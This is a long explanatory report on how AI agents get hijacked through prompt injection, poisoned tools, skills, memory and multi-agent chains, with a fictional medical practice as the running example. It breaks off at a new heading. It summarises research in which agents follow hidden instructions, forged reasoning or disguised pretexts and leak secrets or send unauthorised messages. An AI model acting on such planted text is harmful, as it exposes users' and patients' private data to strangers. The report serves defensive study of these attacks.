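# Hijacking of AI agents, theft of user data, and misuse of that data by developers and operators

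## How an AI agent works and who could abuse it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read data and take actions for someone. A chatbot replies with text, but an agent can also open a mailbox, search a database, book an appointment and send a message, one after another, with nobody typing in between. An agent is of little use without private information and permission to act, and people can abuse both.

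Some of those people are outsiders, who have no legitimate access to the agent's data and must trick the agent or get past the software around it. Others are insiders, who already have access through their jobs at the companies that build and run agents or through some other role.

Brook Street, an imaginary small medical practice, illustrates both. It has four doctors, a front desk, and an agent that reads the practice's email, calendar and patient records and can send messages. Similar products are already on sale. In August 2026 the health-software company Athelas released a suite that lets clinic staff hand scheduling, billing and patient messages to agents, which finish the task instead of recommending a next step, according to LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management*. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reported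 in November that Amazon's agents can now answer a clinic's phone calls on their own, at any hour, and handle several requests in one conversation.

### The agent loop

One morning Ruth Adler, a doctor at Brook Street, asks the agent to go through the overnight email and draft a reply to every patient who wants an appointment. *How the agent loop works*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes the cycle that follows. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes nearly the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

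1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together a prompt. It contains the practice's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and Adler's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs: search the mailbox, say, for messages since six last night.
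3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result, here the text of eleven emails, to the prompt and sends everything to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it, and Adler sees that answer.

The model produces text, and ordinary software, called the harness, acts on that text. Because the model can't reach the mailbox directly, the harness is the natural place for a check. With Anthropic's kit, a business can approve some tools in advance, block others, and require a person's consent for the rest. It can also add its own code to inspect each tool call before it runs. If a call is blocked, the model receives a refusal instead of a result, and it usually tries another route or reports that it could not continue.

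The text going into the model has no such barrier. The context window, which is all the text a model can take into account at one time, holds the practice's rules, Adler's request and the eleven emails in one continuous stream. A stranger could have written any of those emails. OpenAI's interface gives each item a role, and Bolin lists the roles in falling order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The model learned in training to give these roles weight, but nothing in the loop forces it to. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside an email as information and not as commands. That is sensible, but it depends on the model getting it right every time. This is why text that a model mistakes for an order (prompt injection) is a problem.

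Long sessions make this a little worse. When the window nears its limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If Adler said at nine o'clock that nothing should go out without her approval, that instruction may be gone by noon unless someone also put it in the file of standing rules that the harness inserts into every request.

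In the design Bolin describes, the model also keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole history each time. If the first request holds 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each tool call adds 1,000, then after 20 tool calls the harness has made 21 requests. The last one holds 30,000 tokens, and together they hold 420,000. A patient's email that came in with the first tool call has by then gone to the model 20 times, and each time to the developer's servers if the developer hosts the model. Whether the developer keeps a copy depends on the contract. OpenAI offers customers Zero Data Retention, and Bolin says supporting it is one reason Codex works this way.

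### Accounts, credentials and memory

To read Adler's mailbox, the harness must show the mail server that it has permission. It does this with a credential, which is a password, key or token that one program presents to another. If the credential is Adler's own, the mail server's log records the harness's actions as hers, and any message the harness sends to a patient appears to come from her.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two specialists at the US standards institute, describes mistakes people make when giving agents access. Many give the agent their own login. Others issue a long-lived key, because that is the fastest way to get a prototype running, and then leave it in a configuration file or a log. Anyone who finds the key can use it, because it does not prove who is holding it. The institute would prefer each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person it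 works for, and short-lived credentials that cover only what the task needs. Most of the standards for this already exist, including OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password.

Narrow access limits what an agent can do, though. Hersh Solanki of Athelas told LA Times Studios that "an agent can only finish a task when it sees the whole picture." To correct a refused insurance claim, for example, an agent needs the clinical note, the eligibility check, the insurer's history and the payment record in one place. Solanki has a commercial interest, but the description of the work is fair. Buyers want agents to have this pooled access, which is also what makes an agent worth attacking.

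Long-term memory is a store that outlasts the context window. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting such stores, describes how they usually work. The harness writes some entries at the user's request, and the agent writes others when it judges an observation worth keeping. Before a later call to the model, a search step picks out a few entries and inserts them in the prompt. Brook Street's agent might note that Tom Keane, a patient, can only come in the afternoon. It might also note something false from a stranger's email. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test of attacks on agent memory, notes that reading planted text once can influence an agent across many later sessions, long after the text has left the window.

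### Who can see and change what

At Brook Street, Adler is the user, the person the agent serves. The practice is the operator, the business that deploys the agent, and the office manager who administers the agent fills that role day to day. The developer is the AI company that trained the model. The outsider is a stranger who found the practice's email address on its website.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
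|---|---|---|
| Adler (user) | Her mail and calendar, the records her login opens, the agent's answers | What she asks for, and which drafts go out |
| The practice (operator) | All staff accounts and the agent's logs | The standing instructions, the connected accounts, the permission rules |
| The AI company (developer) | The text of each request to the model, as far as contract and company rules allow | The model and its training |
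| The stranger (outsider) | Only the replies that the practice sends | The contents of emails, attachments and web pages that the agent may read |

The stranger's row is unusual because this person sees almost nothing but can still put text into the context window, next to the practice's own rules.

The entries in the developer's row depend heavily on contracts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* describes a workspace for hospitals with role-based access and audit logs. Using the workspace under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, depends on a business associate agreement, the contract the law requires of a company that handles patient data for a clinic.

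These are roles, and one person can hold several. Anthropic distinguishes operators from users by what they do in the conversation, so a doctor who owned the practice and set up the agent she uses would be both. Whether someone is an insider or an outsider depends on the data. Keane may read his own record, but he is an outsider to every other patient's. Adler is an insider to all the records her login opens, so if she looks up a neighbour's out of curiosity, that is insider misuse by a user.

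The company that sells Brook Street a scheduling add-on is harder to classify. If the add-on needs patients' names to work, the company's staff are insiders. If the add-on has no need for patient data and the company hides instructions in it, the company is an outsider that got in as a supplier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) puts suppliers in a separate class and assigns them no trust.

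### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can do. In NIST's draft *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) start by choosing the data that matters, then model attack and defence around it. Chu describes the adversary by position (outside the system, inside it with limited rights, or upstream as a supplier), knowledge of how the system works, goal, and persistence (one attempt or a long campaign).

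In one threat model for Brook Street's patient records, the attacker is a stranger who can send email and is willing to write fifty times, but cannot log in and does not know which model the practice uses. In another, the attacker is the office manager, who can read the agent's logs. A filter on incoming mail might do a great deal to stop the stranger, but it would not stop the manager from reading the logs.

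This matters for reading the research, because a paper's results depend on its threat model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* tests an email assistant much like Brook Street's and assumes that the user and developer are trustworthy and only outside data is suspect. That is a reasonable way to study planted text, but the benchmark's attack success rates don't show whether the developer's employees read transcripts they shouldn't.

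An adversary usually wants to breach either confidentiality or integrity, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) bases its account of attackers on these two goals. Confidentiality concerns who learns the data, while integrity concerns who controls the agent's actions and whether the data stays correct. The office manager who reads the logs breaches only confidentiality, and a stranger whose email makes the agent cancel Thursday's appointments breaches only integrity. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an attack that breaches both, in which the attacker must control the agent's actions to get the data. An email supposedly from a vendor contains instructions in white text, invisible to the reader, that make the agent forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it drafts the replies its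 user asked for.

Distinguishing the two helps when choosing defences. If Brook Street stopped the agent from sending messages, it would close one obvious route for leaks, but the agent could still wreck the calendar.

### When a flow of information is wrong

Confidentiality alone is too crude a standard for a clinic, where information has to move all day. Information scientist Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity fits better. It holds that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it moves). Say Keane writes to Adler that he has run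 out of his antidepressant. Keane is both sender and subject, Adler is the recipient, the type is medication, and the terms are that the information is shared in confidence for treatment. If the agent passes the request to Keane's pharmacy, the recipient changes, but the norms of health care permit it. If the agent sends the same sentence to Keane's employer, the norms forbid it. Because the message is identical in both cases, its sensitivity alone cannot determine whether sending it is acceptable. Consent does not settle the matter either, since Nissenbaum treats it as only one possible transmission principle. A doctor, for example, may have to report an infectious disease to the health authorities whatever the patient prefers.

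An agent can break these norms without any attacker. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a paper that builds the five parameters into an agent's checks, finds three common ways this happens. At Brook Street, for example, the agent might tell the pharmacy about the divorce that Keane also mentioned, which is more than the task needs. It might write the name of the drug into a calendar entry that the whole office can open. Or it might tell the employer only that Keane is at the psychiatric clinic on Tuesdays, and leave the employer to work out the rest. Filters that scan outgoing text have the most trouble with this last case, because the protected fact never appears in the text. An agent's memory can also cause a breach. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) examines the case in which someone shares medical information to get health advice and a system with persistent memory carries it into a setting with different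 norms. The harm comes from moving the information, which the system held legitimately.

The theory's parameters describe information passing from one party to another, so they miss some misuse by insiders. The office manager could search the practice's own records for depressed patients and try to sell them vitamins without passing their information to anyone else. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged adding a sixth parameter for how information is used, and is "increasingly persuaded" that it may be necessary. Nissenbaum also worries about company takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data that the seller could never have sent it.

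*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one agent may work across many settings at once, so its designers can hardly say in advance which norms apply, and researchers disagree about whether to revise the theory, supplement it or replace it. The theory works well for Brook Street because medicine has had centuries to work out who may tell what to whom. It would work much less well for a personal assistant that handles someone's job, family and bank account in the same conversation.

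Brook Street could face three kinds of abuse. In hijacking, an attacker makes the agent take actions that the attacker chose and the user did not want. In extraction, someone gets private data out of the agent, either by hijacking it or sometimes just by asking it the right questions. In insider misuse, someone at the practice or the AI company takes data that their job lets them see, without having to trick the agent, and uses it for something the patient never shared it for.

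## Prompt injection: text that the agent mistakes for an order

An outsider who wants to hijack Brook Street's agent, or get patient data out of it, will usually start with a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone who has no right to direct it. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses examples that Riley Goodside had posted a day earlier. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and write a silly phrase, and the model wrote the phrase even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks.

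Willison saw a security hole because businesses were already building products by adding customers' text to the end of a prewritten prompt. Within days, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and promise to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work.

Those strangers typed their text straight into the product, which makes the injection direct. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker doesn't need to use the product and instead plants instructions in material that a model is likely to read later, such as web pages, emails and code. In one example, text invisible to a human visitor could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open.

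Suppose Brook Street adds a chat window for patients to its website. A patient who types something there that makes the agent drop the practice's rules has carried out a direct injection. If the patient puts the text in an email instead, and Adler's agent reads it the next morning, the injection is indirect and Adler is one of its victims. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) likewise distinguishes a direct attacker, who uses the ordinary user interface, from an indirect attacker, whose text comes from a source with no legitimate authority over the system. Greshake and colleagues describe a case with features of both, in which users copy a passage from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot themselves. The text then arrives in the user's own message, although the user didn't write it and may not have read it.

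### Jailbreaks, lies and bugs

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* distinguishes it from direct injection by whether the request could ever be acceptable. A customer who talks a service agent into explaining the company's secret pricing method is carrying out a direct injection, because the company's auditor could legitimately make the same request. A researcher who asks for help turning anthrax into a weapon is attempting a jailbreak, because the model should refuse that request from anyone.

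Usage varies, however. NIST listed jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which Willison (2024) called a misclassification. His definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires someone to have joined trusted and untrusted text. OpenAI stresses that in both attacks the model follows the wrong instruction. OpenAI is probably right about the cause, but the distinction still matters for defence. An injected instruction can be as ordinary as "forward this email", so a model that refuses every dangerous request may still follow it.

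Lying to an agent is also different from prompt injection, which changes what the agent is trying to do. If an email falsely reports that Keane's pharmacy has moved, and the agent puts the new address in a draft, the agent has done what Adler asked with bad information, a mistake a human secretary could also make.

Attackers mix the two, though. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and falsely stated that the reader's assistant was authorized to look up and submit an employee's details. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI concludes that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

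An ordinary software bug can also let an attacker in without prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to unpack an archive containing a file that later ran as a side effect of normal-looking code. Willison (2026) first discussed this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't, because the model had never followed a planted instruction. He called it a "confused environment attack".

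### Where the SQL comparison breaks down

Willison chose the name because the problem resembled SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language many databases use for commands. A poorly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the name, followed by a new command, the database also runs the new command, which may delete every record.

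Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the username separately. The database treats whatever goes into the gap as a value, so no username can become a command.

Willison hoped language models could work similarly, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with two such inputs, and injections in the data input still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought this would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the way language models were built at the time.

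A database has a grammar that fixes which characters are commands, but a language model has no such grammar and only predicts the next token in a single stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that people with a background in web security often miss this difference and expect a complete fix for prompt injection. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks its builders can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

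Roles are the closest thing a model has to a grammar. Special markers around each piece of text show its role, with separate markers for the model's own reasoning and for a tool's output. An attacker normally can't insert real markers, so if models relied on them, an email in a tool's output could never pass for a request from Adler.

### How a model decides who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on the markers. They first wrote fake reasoning in the style a model uses to think through a problem, and attached it to 313 harmful requests from a standard test. They tried this on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Without the fake reasoning, 0 to 4% of the requests succeeded. With it, 17 to 52% succeeded on the GPT-5 models and more than 80% on the other three.

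Fake reasoning with absurd justifications, such as a rule that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as reasoning with plausible ones (60% against 63%). Style mattered much more, since the success rate fell from 61% to 10% when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic phrasing.

A second version of the experiment used an agent that was asked to summarise a web page and had access to a file of secrets. Hidden text on the page contained an instruction to upload the file. A plain fake command succeeded at most 2% of the time on five of the six models and 26% of the time on the sixth, the small gpt-oss-20b. Forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

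To see why, Ye and colleagues examined four open models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on identical web text wrapped in each of the markers, so it could learn only from the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, where the model's reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning". The score was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. Across 200 real conversations, text that users had written still scored 76 to 88% as "user" after the researchers relabelled it as tool output.

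The probe also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts on one agent, Ye and colleagues kept the hidden command the same and varied only the text around it, which sometimes included a statement that the user had written the command. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the probe scored as least like the user, and 70% of the time in the group it scored as most like the user.

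The rewording experiment is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed little besides style. The probe results are weaker evidence of cause, because wording that makes text look more like a user's could also make it more persuasive in other ways. The probes also covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are thought to be much larger. Still, the result fits David C's description. The markers exist, but in these models they are one clue among several, and an attacker controls most of the others.

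### Leaks that look like routine work

An attacker doesn't always have to impersonate anyone. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a fake secret, a rule against sending it anywhere but one trusted address, and a web page to summarise. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so nothing could leak. An attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean page and tried to leak it when it read the page with the planted text.

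Researchers first tested ten overt kinds of injection, including direct orders, hidden text and appeals to urgency. GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 trials, while a small Llama model leaked it in 19.5%. The researchers then disguised the request as part of the agent's job. Some pages presented the secret as a technical detail that the agent's report had to include, and others used a destination whose name resembled the trusted one. With these disguised requests, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial for two of the wordings.

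GPT-4o apparently ignored the overt requests as irrelevant to its task, rather than refusing them because of the secrecy rule, and followed the reworded ones because they looked like instructions for doing the task. Rahman and Kim tested this by deleting the secrecy rule. The overt requests still never succeeded, and the success rate of the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the noise.

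Success depended heavily on the exact wording. Five paraphrases of one successful page succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96% of the time. But when Rahman and Kim wrote thirteen new pages, each with a different pretext, all 130 trials failed. Sounding routine is therefore not enough, and they could not find a rule that predicted which pretexts would work.

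GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models resist ready-made attacks much better. ChatGPT, as opposed to the bare model, leaked data in none of 48 trials. A separate check that only looked for injections caught every reworded page without a false alarm. The text therefore contained enough evidence to detect the injections, but the agent missed it while writing the summary.

### The formal version

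He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, turn this into a definition. Let $T_u$ be the user's task. Before step $t$, the agent's context is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

which is the task together with the actions so far and the observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model picks its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$.

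The attacker wants the agent to do a different task, $T_m$, but can alter only an observation, not the user's request, the operator's rules or the model. The agent sees $O'_t$ instead of $O_t$, its context becomes $H'_{t+1}$, and the same model may choose an action that serves $T_m$. The attack succeeds if the full run of actions, $\tau$, passes a test for the attacker's goal, $\Phi_{T_m}(\tau) = 1$.

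At Brook Street, $T_u$ might be to draft replies to patients who want appointments, and $T_m$ might be to send Keane's record to a stranger. $O'_t$ would be the results of a mailbox search, with ten genuine emails and one planted one. The test checks whether the agent sent the record.

This definition is a little too wide, because a false fact or Rehberger's archive could also fit it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* counts an event as an indirect injection only if the agent followed an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. If Adler asks an agent to cook from an online recipe, and the recipe gives an oven temperature, following that instruction isn't an injection, because it serves the task even though it comes from a stranger.

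The second condition causes a problem in the same paper. In one of its examples, a recipe site tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. The paper rightly treats this as a security violation. But it also grants that paying with that card serves the shopping task, and under its combined formula an action that serves the task passes the check on sources. Whether the site's instruction counts as an injection therefore depends on how specifically one describes the task.

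### Three hard cases

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) offers a test that avoids some of this. Outside text may guide how the agent does the user's task, but it can't by itself authorise the agent to depart from that task.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in some downloaded code. The code comes with a README, a file of notes for its users, which gives a command for running the tests. Running tests is part of fixing code, so the agent should follow the README. Willison describes a malicious version in which the notes tell the agent to fetch a helper program first, and the helper steals the programmer's data. Fetching the helper looks like guidance for the task but is a departure from it, and the agent can't tell the difference because it doesn't know what the helper does.

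The programmer might also have told the agent to do whatever the README says. OpenAI's 2024 rules for its models, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treat instructions in files as mere information unless the user explicitly says otherwise. He and colleagues exclude such complete delegation from their definition. If a user tells the agent to finish the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit, a stranger can add an item without any trick. The definition does cover partial delegation. For example, a user might tell the agent to write to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob if it isn't. The page's language may properly determine whether the agent writes to Alice or Bob, but if the page gets the agent to write to Carol, that is an injection.

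Suppose Adler's boss, the senior partner at Brook Street, emails her to ask for last month's referral list. If Adler has told the agent to handle the partner's requests, it should send the list. If she only asked for a summary of her mail, it should mention the request and send nothing. The partner can give Adler orders, but an email to Adler isn't an order to her agent, and it might be forged.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested situations like this with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one of them claimed an authority that the user had never given. When the user had asked only for a summary, an open Llama model still sent a reply in 54% of the cases with a false claim and 49.8% of those without. A version of the model trained to resist injections sent replies even more often, in 88.2%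 and 85.1% of cases. Two filters built to detect injections couldn't tell the emails apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the filters because they look for override phrases, which these emails didn't contain. But a filter that sees only the email has no information about what the user asked for, which determines whether sending a reply is right.

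In the last case, Adler asks for a summary of a web page that tells AI tools not to write one. The page's owner has no authority over Adler's agent, so an agent that quietly obeys lets a stranger overrule its user. But the notice isn't a trick, and the owner may have a legal point. Anthropic wants Claude to be less wary of unverified text that asks for more caution, because Claude would agree to such a request from the user anyway. That reasoning suits a request not to swear but works badly here, since Adler wants the summary. The sensible course is to treat the notice as information, tell Adler about it and let her decide. Otherwise a supplier could use a similar notice to keep a product recall out of the summaries that doctors read.

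### Separating instructions from data

All three cases are difficult because people want agents to act on what they read. A rule that outside text must never influence an action would make agents safe but nearly useless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, and if it's true, the agent should act on it. A defence that stops anything in the email from influencing the agent would then block a legitimate refund.

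They also argue that no policy can get every case right. If two situations look identical to the agent, but the approval is real in one and invented by an attacker in the other, the agent must act with the same probability, $p$, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the genuine request with probability $1 - p$, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

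The argument is sound, but it applies only where the agent can't check the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist. The agent could ask the user, look up the approval in the department's records, or rely on a cryptographic signature from the sender. Each check resolves some of the ambiguous cases, but takes time and makes the agent less convenient to use. Offices manage much the same problem with human assistants.

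The harness can partly separate text by who wrote it. It can record that a passage came from the mailbox and not from Adler, and keep that record outside the model, where no wording in the passage can change it. The record doesn't show how much weight Adler wanted the passage to have. She would have to say so, which helps, though most users won't think to do it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the figure fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

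## Hijacking: when someone else steers the agent's actions

Hijacking is a breach of integrity, because an attacker gains control of what the agent does. It often starts with a prompt injection, but an injected instruction may only change the agent's tone. An attacker can also steer an agent without writing any text for the model to read, as researchers showed in 2026 with Anthropic's browser extension.

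### The confused deputy

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes in. The compiler also kept statistics in a file of its own, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the records.

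The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, which it did, but not whether the customer had permission. Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one.

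Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A customer with no capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to write to it.

Capabilities can limit what a confused agent does by narrowing its permissions, but they don't stop it from being confused. Brook Street's agent can send mail as Adler, and a stranger's email supplies only words, much as the customer supplied only a file name. Capabilities could stop the agent from using a permission that Adler never gave it. But Adler did give it permission to send mail, and the model decides when to use it after reading the stranger's words. Hardy's compiler handled the debugging notes and the statistics in separate pieces of code, so an engineer could attach the right authority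 to each. A language model has no such separation between Adler's purposes and the stranger's.

### Changing the action or only its details

Researchers borrow two terms from programming to describe what an attacker changes. Control flow is the order in which a program takes its steps, and data flow is the movement of values between those steps. A control-flow attack changes which action the agent takes. A data-flow attack changes the content of an action the agent would have taken anyway, such as the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment or the link in a message.

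*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a banking example of each. In the first, a user asks an agent to check that a refund has arrived and move the same amount into savings, but planted text makes the agent pay a bill instead. In the second, a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A fake correction in the transaction record changes the total, so the agent sends the colleague the wrong amount. In a similar example from *VIGIL* (2026), an agent has to pay an invoice, but the tool that reads it returns a fake system notice, and the agent pays 9,999 instead of the invoiced amount.

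Data-flow attacks are usually harder to block because the action is legitimate. If the harness limited the banking agent to looking up transactions and making transfers, it would prevent the unwanted bill payment. It would not stop the agent from transferring the wrong amount for dinner, because the task needs the transfer tool. Fixing the agent's plan before it reads any outside text would not prevent this either, since the total still has to come from the transaction record. Asking the user to approve the transfer might not help much, because the user would see the expected action and colleague and would have to remember what dinner cost to notice the error.

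Some detection software matches text in an agent's tool call to the source it was copied from. This can catch a data-flow attack, in which the attacker's value ends up in the call, but it can miss a control-flow attack, which affects the agent's choice of tool and not just the content of the call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a control-flow attack in which a poisoned search result makes an agent call a tool that sends data out instead of the code-running tool it would normally have called. To detect this, the paper's method replaces the suspicious result with neutral text and checks whether the agent still makes the call. The example is imperfect because the attacker's web address appears in both the search result and the call, so a tracker that looked for unfamiliar addresses might have caught it.

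### Where attackers get in

Web pages are an easy place to plant instructions because anyone can publish one. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Some of the planted instructions they found were pranks, such as telling AI tools to write like a bird. Others were attempts at theft or sabotage. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction, with instructions for any agent able to make payments. The people who plant these instructions hide them from human visitors by shrinking the text to a single pixel, making it almost transparent or putting it in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The article doesn't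 mention any agent that made the payment.

An attacker can use email to target a specific person. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in AI office software that could let hidden instructions in an email make the software send out documents when the user asked for an inbox briefing. The user didn't have to click on anything.

Programmers' agents also read code repositories, which are shared folders of code and supporting files. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a hostile repository could make Claude Code leak a developer's Anthropic API keys, which give programs access to Anthropic's models. Some files in a repository also configure the agent. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 exploited configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor,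 among other things. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages. A malicious configuration file is especially dangerous because it can take effect whenever someone opens the project, long after it was downloaded.

Attackers can also hijack an agent through tool descriptions, because the model uses them to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) demonstrates an attack that makes small changes to an ordinary description so that the model inserts a value the attacker chose, such as the recipient of a payment. Security guidelines suggest warning users about descriptions longer than 500 characters, but this attack avoids long additions. It also keeps the genuine guidance, so the tool still appears to work normally. Add-on skills, which are packaged instructions that people install to teach an agent a new task, create a similar risk. The model is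 supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so checking for text that looks like instructions can't distinguish a malicious skill from a legitimate one.

An agent can also pass an attack to other agents. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a small company system with three agents. An orchestrator took the user's request and divided up the work, a second agent looked things up in a staff database, and a third sent emails. The database agent could read employees' social security numbers only when the user had permission to see them, so an attacker without that permission couldn't get the numbers by asking, however they worded the request.

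The attacker instead planted text in a public part of the database, in the field for a department's name, and waited. When a user with permission asked which department an employee worked in, the following happened:

1. The database agent read the planted text and retrieved the private numbers.
2. It returned the numbers to the orchestrator, along with an instruction to send them to the attacker's address.
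3. The orchestrator passed the job to the email agent, which sent them.

This is a confused deputy working through intermediaries. The access control worked as designed, because the person asking did have permission.

Naik and colleagues ran the test 3,000 times on each of five models. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once every four to nine user questions, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its structure. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. But when the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini for the other two agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so the text no longer looked suspicious when it reached Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers swapped the models, the system leaked rarely or never. The agent that reads the outside text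 first therefore seems to need the most resistance, though an operator might be tempted to use a cheaper model for routine lookups. All five models date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Other software on the user's computer can also hijack an agent. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets Claude act in a browser where the user is logged in to email and other accounts. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts that another extension had put there. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside commands to nine fixed tasks. One has Claude read the user's Gmail, and others involve the user's calendar and latest Google document.

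In July another company, Manifold Security, reported that the fix was incomplete. The extension starts one of the nine tasks when it detects a click on a certain button, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click, which browsers record. Another extension could therefore fake the click. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but it ran without approval if the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking". The Hacker News examined the current version and confirmed the flaw, which Anthropic had not fixed as of July 14. Manifold had reported it in May, and Anthropic closed that report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's earlier report.

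Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but the definition in the previous section doesn't fit well, because the attacker plants no text and Claude follows Anthropic's own instructions. The flaw worked with all three Claude models offered in the extension. Training a model to resist injections wouldn't fix it, because the model receives a genuine prompt and can't detect that nobody asked for it. The fix belongs in the extension's code, where Manifold says one line would reject fake clicks. The limit of nine tasks did help, since an attacker could no longer write Claude's instructions. An attacker who started the Gmail task would also still need a way to get the mail out.

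### Memory that keeps the attacker's text

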